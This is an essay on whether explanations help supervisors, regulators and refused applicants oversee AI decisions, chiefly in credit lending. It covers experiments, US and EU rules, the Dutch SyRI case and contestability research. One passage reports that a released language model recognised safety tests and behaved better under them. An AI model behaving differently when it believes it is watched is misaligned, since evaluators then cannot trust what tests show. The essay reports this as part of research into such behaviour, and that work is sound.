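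An earlier abstract of the same research, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), distinguishes objective from subjective criteria. Screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it gave reasons, but the reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. This would fit the idea that people accept a plausible explanation mainly when they have nothing to check it against. Mouse-tracking data also showed that screeners who engaged more with the AI's recommendations to fail an entry on objective criteria overrode more of them, especially when the AI gave reasons. So the reasons may help people who examine them closely but mislead those who don't.

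Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus found that people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they revised the paper to report that the differences in catching errors between the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The result narrowly misses the usual threshold, so it is still some evidence that fluent explanations do harm, but it does not establish that showing only the probability doubles the share of errors people catch.

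### Whether supervisors read them

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a user study in which the researchers had assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail. When they analysed the data, they found that participants had not always done so.

Some people who supervise a system have a reason to avoid its explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and decide who would get real $10,000 loans. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the AI's risk prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it. Officers who earned more if the borrower repaid were more eager to see predictions and more likely to avoid explanations, particularly when they knew the explanation might involve race or gender. In one condition, they skipped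 the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than officers whose pay didn't depend on repayment. This gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

Officers who did look at an explanation were more likely to overrule the AI when the explanation revealed that it had penalised non-white or female borrowers. An explanation can therefore expose a problem to a supervisor who would rather not know about it, but a lender that pays its officers based on loan repayment gives them a motive not to open the explanation.

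People also misjudge when an explanation would be useful. In another experiment, Chan asked participants how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap had caused an AI to label a loan high-risk. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because the label was probably wrong if the gap had caused it. Yet participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation. Their offers rose only when Chan walked them through the reasoning, which raised them by 23.7%. An officer who holds the applicant's payslip could easily make the same mistake. The officer knows that the applicant has been in the job for 18 months, but not that the figure of 8 months decided the case, and may not think to ask.

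### Time, pay and authority

Checking also becomes less rewarding as models improve. If an officer takes three minutes to review each decision and the model errs once in 50 decisions, she spends two and a half hours reviewing for every error. If it errs once in 500, she spends 25 hours. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research showing that an organisation has to pay people much more to stay vigilant as errors become rarer. Some organisations may rationally prefer a less reliable system that keeps its supervisors alert.

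Paying people for accuracy does help, at least when AI advice comes without an explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, on questions that the AI always got wrong. People who could see its advice answered more questions but were right about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the advice less and were more accurate, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

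Authority is harder to study in a laboratory, because participants usually make the final decision and have no manager who complains when they overrule the software. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, warns that including a human is unlikely by itself to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because organisations implement oversight badly or the person lacks control over the system. A better explanation won't help an officer who doesn't have the authority to stop the refusal.

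### What 30 experts thought

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 30 experts whether they agreed that "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* reports that 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Most regarded oversight and explanation as complementary. Bruno Bioni, the founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, said that having one doesn't make the other less relevant. Linda Leopold of the clothing company H&M argued that effective oversight relies on explainability. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that without insight into how a system reaches its conclusions, the human becomes "a rubber stamp".

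A minority were doubtful about explanations themselves. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo called AI explainability "a fallacy", arguing that AI reasoning now rivals the human brain in complexity. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute thought that oversight doesn't remove the need for explanations, but that explanations are sometimes impossible and organisations then need strong oversight and subject expertise.

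The 77% is 23 people whom the organisers chose, so it isn't an estimate of what AI experts in general believe. It also measures something different from the experiments. Someone could accept that explanations rarely help supervisors catch errors and still disagree with the statement, because developers need explanations to fix a system or because customers who are refused are entitled to them. Several panellists gave reasons of this kind. The statement also refers to "effective" oversight, which presupposes that oversight works, while the experiments test whether explanations help it to work.

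The evidence on single decisions is mostly against Gupta's warning. The screeners in Lane and colleagues' experiment agreed with the AI more when it gave reasons, which is closer to rubber-stamping. But people who run these systems have seen things that short experiments can't reproduce, such as how an officer's attention changes after a year of approving the same software's decisions. They may also be thinking of a supervisor who studies a model over many months and has it retrained. Gupta could still be right about that kind of supervisor, because these experiments tested people who judged one case at a time.

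The article's practical advice fits the experimental evidence better than the vote does. It recommends that systems produce evidence for or against their results and show confidence scores, and that organisations compare rejection rates in use with those in testing. The officer reviewing the applicant's loan would then have the payslip in front of her. If the lender's job records had gone out of date since testing, the rejection rate might well rise, and a supervisor could investigate without reading any explanations.

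## Whether explainable systems are easier to regulate

The lender's own supervisor can compare a job record with a payslip at any time, but a regulator oversees many lenders from outside and depends on what each one keeps and hands over. The regulator has five main tasks: setting a standard, approving a system, monitoring it in use, investigating complaints and ordering corrections.

Three hypothetical lenders answer to the same regulator. The scorecard lender uses three short rules that anyone can read. The attribution lender uses an opaque model and sends a feature attribution with every refusal. The audited lender also uses an opaque model and explains nothing, but it keeps every application file and every version of the model, tests its results by group, and lets outside auditors run the model.

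### Setting a standard and approving a system

A standard can restrict what goes into a model or what comes out of it. If the regulator bans postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity, it can enforce the ban equally well against all three lenders, since it only needs a list of each model's inputs. Less obvious proxies are much harder to deal with. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can be such proxies. An examiner who reads "add 0.006 for every month in the current job" knows exactly what the scorecard does. But she can't learn from any description of the model whether one ethnic group changes jobs more often than another, because that is a fact about the applicants.

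If the standard concerns results, such as a maximum error rate, the regulator has to test each lender's model on past applications, whether or not it can read the model. But reading the scorecard helps the examiner decide what to test. She can see from the rule about jobs that someone who returns to work after raising children will start from zero, even if the test data include nobody like that. With an opaque model, she has to think of the case herself and run it. The attribution lender's letters don't help much, because they describe only applications already made.

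### Finding discrimination without explaining a decision

To monitor the audited lender, the regulator asks for the results of 2,000 applications, half of them from each of two ethnic groups. These invented figures show what it might receive:

| | Approved, lower income | Approved, higher income | Approved, all | Repaid, among those scoring 0.50 to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 480 of 600 (80%) | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |
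| Group B | 210 of 600 (35%) | 260 of 400 (65%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 128 of 200 (64%) |

The lender's approval rate is 21 percentage points higher for Group A than for Group B. Part of the gap arises because more people in Group B have lower incomes. If the lender had approved Group B at Group A's rate within each income band, it would have approved 62% of Group B, so income accounts for 6 points of the gap and the other 15 are unexplained.

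The last column is evidence against one defence a lender might offer, that Group B is riskier in some other way. The model gave all 400 of these people about the same chance of repaying, but those in Group B repaid more often. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The model therefore seems to underrate Group B near the pass mark, and it has probably refused some people in Group B who were better risks than people it approved from Group A. The regulator can establish all this without explaining any individual decision.

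The table doesn't show which input is responsible, whether the lender knew, or which of the 530 refused applicants in Group B should have got their loans. Suppose the auditors rerun all 2,000 applications without the job records, and the gap within each income band falls from 15 points to 5. They now know that job records account for most of the gap. They could have found the same lead in attributions, if time in the job lowered Group B's scores more, on average, than other applicants' scores. But they still can't tell whether the rule is too harsh on people who change jobs or whether the records for Group B are out of date. Somebody has to compare the records with payslips to find out.

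Such a table also requires data on who belongs to which group. American law generally bars lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so testers often have to estimate it from names and addresses.

### Investigating a complaint and ordering a correction

When the loan applicant complains and sends in her payslip, an examiner at the scorecard lender can settle the matter by hand, since ten more months at 0.006 each raise her score from 0.46 to 0.52. At either of the other lenders, the examiner has to rerun the model with 18 months instead of 8. This takes a few seconds if the lender has kept the version of the model that refused her, and may be impossible if it hasn't. The attribution shows the examiner that time in the job mattered, but the rerun would have shown that anyway.

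Interpretable models are most clearly easier to regulate when the regulator orders a correction. The regulator can tell a lender that uses a scorecard to count time with a previous employer, then check that the new rule does so. An opaque model may have no single rule to change, in which case the lender has to retrain it. Retraining can alter decisions about people unconnected to the complaint, so the regulator has to test the results again.

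Compensating people harmed by the old rule depends on having kept their applications. The audited lender can run the corrected model on every stored application and list the people who would have passed. A scorecard lender that deleted its files can't do this, even if its rules are easy to read.

### The American duty to state reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

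The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives its official interpretation of the rule in *Comment for 1002.9*. Lenders must state their real reasons for refusing an applicant. If a lender scores the age of an applicant's car and refuses her mainly because of it, the lender has to say so, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. If an officer refuses someone who passed the scoring stage, the reasons have to come from what the officer reviewed. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

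The duty is limited because a lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, the CFPB says a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The loan applicant's lender could therefore write "time in current job" and leave out the 8 months.

The CFPB also describes two acceptable ways of picking the principal reasons from a score. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. These correspond to the two SHAP baselines, one of which ranked the loan applicant's debt first and the other her time in the job, so her lender could lawfully list either one first in the letter.

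Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as on a scorecard. A lender whose model combines hundreds of interacting inputs must work out each factor's share before it can apply either method, and attribution software is one way to do this. The duty therefore made scorecards cheaper to use without banning more complex models, and it gave lenders with complex models a reason to buy explanation tools. It is harder to say how many lenders kept their scorecards because of the duty, since scorecards were also familiar and cheap to run.

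The CFPB eventually addressed complex models directly. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender can't use an algorithm if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. On this reading, the duty to explain limits which models a lender may use. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender using AI can't choose the closest reason on the agency's sample form if it isn't the real one.

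The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation and the official comment remain, so a lender that gives a false reason still breaks the law. Lenders no longer have the agency's clear warning that complexity is no excuse, but a court could easily reach the same conclusion from the requirement that reasons be accurate.

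### Reasons without outcome tests

The CFPB has since made a bigger change to the rules on discrimination in lending. Under disparate impact, a lender could break the law through a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if it didn't intend to. Evidence like the table above was central to such cases. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the agency finalised a rule ending its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate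 impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

The change may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the CFPB's rule in federal court in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep their own strict anti-discrimination rules (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*).

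Federal supervision of models has become looser too. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, announced new joint guidance with the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer. The document replaced guidance from 2011 and rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance covers testing, validation and monitoring, but it sets no enforceable standards, and banks won't face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. In November PYMNTS reported that the OCC was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, so its approach may be changing again.

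Some states are moving in the opposite direction. State banking regulators have shown banks how examiners may assess their AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). From January, Colorado's law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). The duty to show the data would help the loan applicant more than the federal duty to state reasons, because she would see the 8 months.

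For now, a federal regulator can require a reason for every refusal in Group B, but the CFPB won't treat the 15-point gap as a violation in itself. If 300 letters list "time in current job" as the reason, each may be accurate, but a person reading them one at a time won't notice that the model underrates the whole group.

### SyRI: a simple model that nobody could check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It linked up to 17 categories of data, including work, housing and debts, from bodies such as the tax office, the benefits agency and local councils. If the system flagged someone and analysts confirmed the flag, the ministry issued a risk report marking the person as worth investigating. The government didn't have to tell people about these reports, and could keep them for two years.

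Civil society groups and a trade union federation sued. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court had to decide whether the law authorising the system struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life. The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that linking files could be a legitimate way to fight it.

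The two sides disagreed about what SyRI was. The claimants described it as a dragnet that used deep learning. The State said it compared existing records using "a simple decision tree", with points for each risk indicator, more points for rarer ones, and a cut-off below which nothing happened. If that was right, SyRI was close to an interpretable model.

But the State wouldn't disclose the indicators or the model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore couldn't assess whether the State's description was correct, or check its claim that inspectors had validated the model. The court accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI wasn't using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed it.

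This secrecy affected several of the regulator's tasks. People couldn't easily defend themselves against a risk report, and those without one couldn't find out whether the government had used their data properly. The State admitted that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would make biased connections, for example with low income or an immigrant background, and couldn't tell whether the safeguards against this worked. Analysts looked for false positives before issuing a report, but the court thought this insufficient because nobody outside knew how they made the final selection.

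The court held that the SyRI provisions violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and were not binding on the successful claimants and the people they represented. Besides the secrecy, the court objected that the law allowed the government to use a huge amount of data without requiring an independent body to check beforehand whether a project needed all of it.

Human Rights Watch (2020) welcomed the judgment as showing that transparency is needed to guard against abuse, while a commentary from the University of Antwerp described its main lesson as "transparency in the interest of verifiability". The second description is closer to what the court decided. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" the lack of further legal safeguards to compensate, and it refused to order the State to give the claimants the model. It might therefore have accepted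 a secret model that had been thoroughly and independently tested, though the judges didn't say what testing would have been enough. Kroll and colleagues' cryptographic proofs could have shown that the State applied one fixed model to everyone, but not that the model was fair.

SyRI is also a warning that even an interpretable model, such as a decision tree, is easy to regulate only if the regulator can see it and somebody can confirm that it is the one in use.

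### When another company has the evidence

Organisations may be unable to explain a decision even when they want to. The loan applicant's lender might buy job records from a credit agency, use one company's language model to read payslips, and pay another company to calculate the score before its own software applies the pass mark. In the SCHUFA case, the lender that refused the loan didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

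In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Piernot and Ana Jankov argue that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation has the legal duty. But that organisation often lacks the evidence to reconstruct the decision. Companies commonly log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but often not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, or the thresholds and later processing that shaped the result.

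Suppose the language model misread the applicant's payslip in March and the provider replaced the model in June. When she complains in September, the lender runs the payslip through the new version and gets 18 months. The lender then knows the figure was wrong, but can't tell whether the old model, the credit agency or its own software produced it. It can correct her file, but it can't easily find other customers with the same error. An interpretable scorecard at the end of the chain wouldn't solve either problem.

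Under the 2022 circular, American regulators used to require lenders to send accurate reasons even if a third party supplied the model, as FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* explained. That gave lenders a motive to demand information from their suppliers, but a small lender may have little power over a large technology company. A regulator could help by requiring suppliers to keep old versions of their models available for as long as customers can complain, or at least to keep enough records to reconstruct the result. This would add to suppliers' costs, but it would help with explanation, audit and correction.

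### General-purpose models

Explanations have so far played a small part in decisions about releasing general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Some developers employ interpretability researchers, who try to identify the internal patterns that produce a model's behaviour. Anthropic first included this work in its pre-release tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. During safety tests, the model often wrote that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to ordinary use. When researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

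The finding gave Anthropic a reason to trust its behavioural tests a little less, which is useful evidence for anyone deciding whether to approve a model. Anthropic still released the model, and the finding fell far short of explaining how the model reaches its answers. Regulators haven't demanded such an explanation. In its 2025 code of practice, the EU asks developers of the most capable models for safety evaluations, risk documentation and incident reports. The American banking agencies left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance, though they plan to ask for information about how banks use it.

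### Explanations in place of stronger controls

Some critics fear that explanations make regulation worse by giving companies something to show in place of tests, audits and penalties. Huang and Hooker call one version of this "interpretability arbitrage". Insurers often use a plot of how predicted risk changes with a driver's age. To draw it, software gives every customer in the data the same age, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other ages. Some of these customers could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. A company can change its model's predictions for these impossible customers until the plot looks flat, while still charging real young drivers much the same as before.

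An outcome test would catch this, because it uses real customers. But a board or regulator that has already seen a reassuring plot may not ask for the test.

Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation tools. Most used them internally to help engineers find faults, rather than to inform customers or outsiders. The article argues that people affected by a system shouldn't have to judge whether it is good enough or force changes themselves, and calls for independent audits and updated liability rules. In one of its examples, pupils in England were furious about an algorithm that graded them in 2020 partly on their schools' past results, even though they could understand the rule.

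That example also supports the other side. Pupils could protest against the weight given to their schools because they knew about it, and the government abandoned the grades within days. Their protest worked because the decision affected so many people at once and ministers feared their anger. A single borrower who is refused a loan can't exert that kind of pressure.

Defenders of explainability can also reply that Huang and Hooker's example is an argument against accepting plots of an opaque model, and is weaker against interpretable models. If an insurer with a short scorecard added a special rule for 20-year-olds with 30 years of experience, any examiner who read the scorecard would see it. A duty to explain can also be a strong control if it bars companies from using models they can't explain, which was the CFPB's position between 2022 and 2025.

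The American changes of 2026 only partly fit the critics' fear. The CFPB kept the duty to state reasons and dropped the outcome tests, so regulation now depends more on explanations. But the agency based the change on its reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, not on a claim that explanations had made the tests unnecessary. The change may also make knowledge of the model more valuable to regulators. If only intentional discrimination is unlawful, a gap in approval rates is no longer enough to show a violation, and regulators have to find out why the lender chose an input and what it knew about the input's effects. They are more likely to find that in the lender's emails and test reports than in an attribution.

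A regulator that could demand only one thing from a lender should ask for the complete application files together with the old versions of the model. It could use them to test outcomes, rerun disputed decisions and produce its own explanations, but it couldn't reconstruct the files from the lender's explanations.

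## Whether an explanation gives a person grounds to challenge a decision

A regulator can demand a lender's files and old models, but a refused borrower usually has to start from the explanation that came with the refusal. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) hoped that a counterfactual could be enough. They wanted explanations to help people understand decisions and act on them, partly by giving people grounds to contest them. In their example, a lender tells a customer that it refused him because he earned £30,000 and would have lent to him if he had earned £45,000. He knows something is wrong if he actually earns £50,000, but if the £30,000 figure is correct, he needs some other way to tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

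### When an explanation clashes with common sense

Many people would look for something absurd in the explanation. If it implies that asking for a bigger loan would have improved a loan applicant's chances, he will suspect that the model is broken. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, observe that people usually rely on intuition, without acknowledging it, to move from describing a rule to judging it. They find this unsatisfying because people often value machine learning for finding patterns that defy intuition. A strange rule could therefore be an error or a real pattern that people had missed.

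Freiesleben and colleagues ask how much such a clash would prove even if the intuition were right. They pair three rules of thumb with three kinds of explanation:

- People who are nearly identical should get the same decision. A counterfactual can clash with this by describing a near twin whom the model would have approved.
- More of a good thing, such as income, shouldn't lower a score. LIME can clash with this by giving income a negative slope.
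- Certain facts are enough to settle a case. An Anchor, which is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision to similar people, can clash with this by showing that the model treats other facts as decisive.

To normative and epistemic contestability they add two weaker levels, which concern errors about similar people. The table runs from the best ground for a challenge to the worst:

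| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | At best, relevant facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't fit her true features | A wrong entry in her file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision about some similar person is wrong | A counterfactual or an Anchor that clashes with a correct intuition |
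| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate for some similar person is wrong | A LIME explanation that clashes with a correct intuition |

Only the top two levels concern the person complaining. The bottom two are weak reasons to reverse a particular refusal, because most models make errors somewhere.

### The wrong twin

The theorem about counterfactuals says that if two nearly identical people should get the same decision and the model treats them differently, it must be wrong about one of them. But the error may be in the other person's decision, rather than the one being challenged.

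Freiesleben and colleagues give an artificial example of a lender with a pass mark of 0.5. Its model doubles the true probability of repayment for everyone whose probability is below 0.5. A man with a true probability of 0.2 scores 0.4, and the lender rightly refuses him. A similar applicant with a true probability of 0.26 scores 0.52 and gets a loan. The man can prove that the lender should have treated them alike, but the proper correction is to refuse them both.

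LIME does even worse in the next example. Among people whose true probability of repaying is above 0.5, the same model gives lower scores to those who are more likely to repay. Someone with a true probability of 0.6 scores 0.8, and LIME correctly reports the absurd result that becoming a better risk would lower the score. Although the estimates are wrong, everyone within 0.1 of this person deserves a loan and gets one.

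The intuition about twins is also less reliable than it looks, because any pass mark separates some near twins. The loan applicant would have failed with an income of €33,900 and passed with €34,000. The lender can accept that the two incomes are almost the same and still defend a cutoff between them.

Still, Freiesleben and colleagues found a striking clash in a well-known set of German credit data. Their model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. They had deliberately made the model too complex, and it got 68% of its test cases right. Since 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have been more accurate. The clash is therefore good evidence against using the model, but it doesn't show whether this applicant would have repaid.

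An explanation showing that a model rewards people for borrowing more might still give a lender enough reason to review a decision, which is all Huang and Grote require. Freiesleben and colleagues ask instead what should reverse a decision, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

### A wrong entry in the file

The loan applicant has one of the best grounds for reversal, because correcting the 8 months to 18 raises her score from 0.46 to 0.52. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a decision is epistemically contestable if the model decides correctly when its data are correct. The lender can hardly reject that assumption, because doing so would mean questioning the model it relies on.

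The correction also has to change the decision. If she had been in the job for 14 months, her score would have risen only to 0.496. The lender would have had to correct its record, but she would have had no grounds to claim the loan.

To find out whether an error matters, she needs to be able to enter a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's output, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. This could help her even if she has never seen her file. Suppose she enters her real income, debt and time in the job, and the model approves her. If the lender is running the same model, its record must differ from what she entered, because it refused her. She can then change one entry at a time to find which one changes the decision.

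A counterfactual would reveal the error only if the lender happened to report one about her time in the job. Huang and Grote think it is much better to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct. This also costs little, and a lender could do it before making the decision.

### A hundred equally good models

Now suppose the file is correct and she has been in the job for only 8 months. She could still ask whether another, equally accurate model would have approved her. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. It arises because developers make choices that the data don't settle, and some of those choices are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training.

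Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, and 38 approve her while 62 refuse. If she should get the loan, 62 of the models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 38 are. So whichever decision is correct, the estimated chance that a model drawn at random from this process gets her case wrong is at least 38%.

The result in Freiesleben and colleagues holds only if her file contains no errors, the lender draws the models at random, and the lender has no good reason to think that the one it uses is better than the rest. The 38% is also an estimate, and another 100 models could easily give 33% or 43%.

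The 38% figure measures how unreliable the lender's process is for someone like her, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusing her was correct, the 38% are the models that would have approved her, and the lender happened to use one of the others. The figure would be the same if 62 models had approved her and 38 had refused, but she would then have a much better case, because the lender's model would be in the minority. She should therefore ask for the count in each direction as well as the bound.

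Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. That seems too strong here, since only 38 of the 100 models approved her. A lender could reasonably reply that most of its models refused her. But it could hardly keep treating the case as clear-cut, and a person should review it. A refusal could be wrong even if all 100 models agreed on it. The bound would then be zero, but the models learned from the same data and could all have learned the same mistake.

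### A fact the model never saw

Her remaining option is to accept the model's answer but argue that the model left something out. Suppose she has paid €900 in rent on time every month for six years, and the lender's model has no input for rent. Among people with her income, debt and time in the job, 46% repay. Among those who also have a rent record like hers, 58% repay. The refusal was correct given the three facts the model used, but it was wrong once her rent record is included. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact like her rent record overruling evidence.

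They justify it by the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also prove that if a lender knows the true probabilities both with and without the extra fact, using the fact will lead to no more wrong decisions on average than ignoring it.

The proof works for a pass mark of 0.50, like this lender's, but not for every pass mark. A more cautious lender might require 0.90 and approve a group in which 92% repay, making 8 mistakes per 100 people. If a new fact then splits the group into one half that repays 99% of the time and another that repays 85% of the time, the lender refuses the second half and makes 43 mistakes per 100 instead of 8. Nearly all of these are refusals of people who would have repaid. The lender may still prefer this result because it minds bad loans much more than lost customers.

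In practice the lender won't know the 58% either, because it has no model that includes rent. The applicant has to persuade someone that her record matters enough, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. She will also choose what to send, so if she leaves out two years of late phone bills, the lender will have more evidence than before but not all of it.

An explanation can help a person challenge a decision by showing her what to rebut. In Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that it would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he now has a good argument that his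 case is among the 5% it gets wrong. He can make this argument only because he knows about iron, anaemia and his own condition, which is a lot to expect of most patients.

### Objecting to the rule itself

All of this evidence helps people hold the lender to its own standards. But someone who thinks that time in the job is an unfair measure, or that the pass mark is too high, needs to know why the lender chose that measure or pass mark. Selbst and Barocas therefore call for explanations of how developers built a model. Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose that organisations write such explanations for the people affected, including why they chose one data source over another and whom that choice might harm. They present this as a research agenda and haven't tested whether it helps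 anyone win a challenge.

An individual can most easily challenge a rule when it discriminates, and a counterfactual can be powerful in such cases. Huang and Grote imagine that an employer rejects Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white. He can use the first counterfactual to decide what to do next, and the second as a reason to demand that the employer revoke the decision. One counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes, because discrimination usually concerns things a person can't change, such as race, age or sex. Software that looks for the smallest or most practical change will therefore tend to miss the counterfactual Kenji needs to challenge the decision.

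Sullivan and Kasirzadeh wanted institutions to give the explanation that best conveys why they made the decision. Huang and Grote reply that this isn't enough for a person to challenge the decision, because race may be far from the main reason for a rejection and still have changed the result.

Checking one forbidden feature at a time isn't enough either. Suppose a model gives a woman from an ethnic minority a score of 0.46, and the pass mark is 0.50. Changing only her sex or only her ethnicity in the file raises the score to 0.49, so she is still refused, but changing both raises it to 0.52. Each counterfactual takes little computation, but the number needed for a complete set grows exponentially with the number of forbidden features. Two yes-or-no features require three counterfactuals, five require 31, and ten require 1,023.

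Finding no problem with any combination still wouldn't rule out discrimination. Many models don't take race as an input, so a test can't change it, but a postcode can have much the same effect as race.

The same counterfactual may also help one person challenge a decision but not another. Employers rejected Kyle Behm after personality tests. He could use the fact that a better result would have got him an interview, because reports from earlier jobs showed that his bipolar disorder hadn't affected his work. An applicant with the same score and no such reports would have a weaker case.

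### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote would let people choose their own counterfactuals, since nobody can pick the right one for everyone in advance. Each person could query the model a limited number of times, which would make it harder for the institution to select only convenient explanations. A case worker would help people decide what to ask. Huang and Grote compare the case worker to a doctor seeing a patient about a headache. The patient knows her own habits but not which of them matter, and a good doctor knows what to ask.

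Stewart proposes a more detailed version called counterfactual interrogation. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask for access to a test version of the system and submit up to 50 queries. The test version would return a score, a measure of its uncertainty and a ranking against other applicants, but nothing about the model's internal workings. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the person challenging the decision.

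In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old engineer called Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring system with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to explain why the year should matter, although the higher score wouldn't automatically get her the job.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give Europeans a right to much of this. The right to express a point of view could cover overruling evidence, and a right to an explanation could include what-if access and the degree of multiplicity. The claim to see one's own data is the strongest, because the right of access already covers it. The claim about multiplicity looks the weakest, because a lender that has trained only one model has no results from 99 others to disclose. The law would have to require the lender to produce them.

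### What 168 legal cases show

Stewart argues that people need such evidentiary rights because explanations alone don't win cases. Of the 168 legal disputes Stewart draws on, from 2012 to 2025, 120 had ended. Claimants who got access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 of these cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those who didn't. The one success without such evidence was a dispute over mass lockouts from unemployment benefits in California, where public outcry and pressure from legislators reversed the policy.

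The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among claimants with evidence, 94% succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score in sentencing, although the defendant couldn't check how the software had weighed the facts about him.

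These figures can't show that access to evidence causes people to win, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and claimants with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. The coding makes this problem worse because, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations and no access if their claims remained general. A case could therefore count as one with access to evidence partly because it was well prepared.

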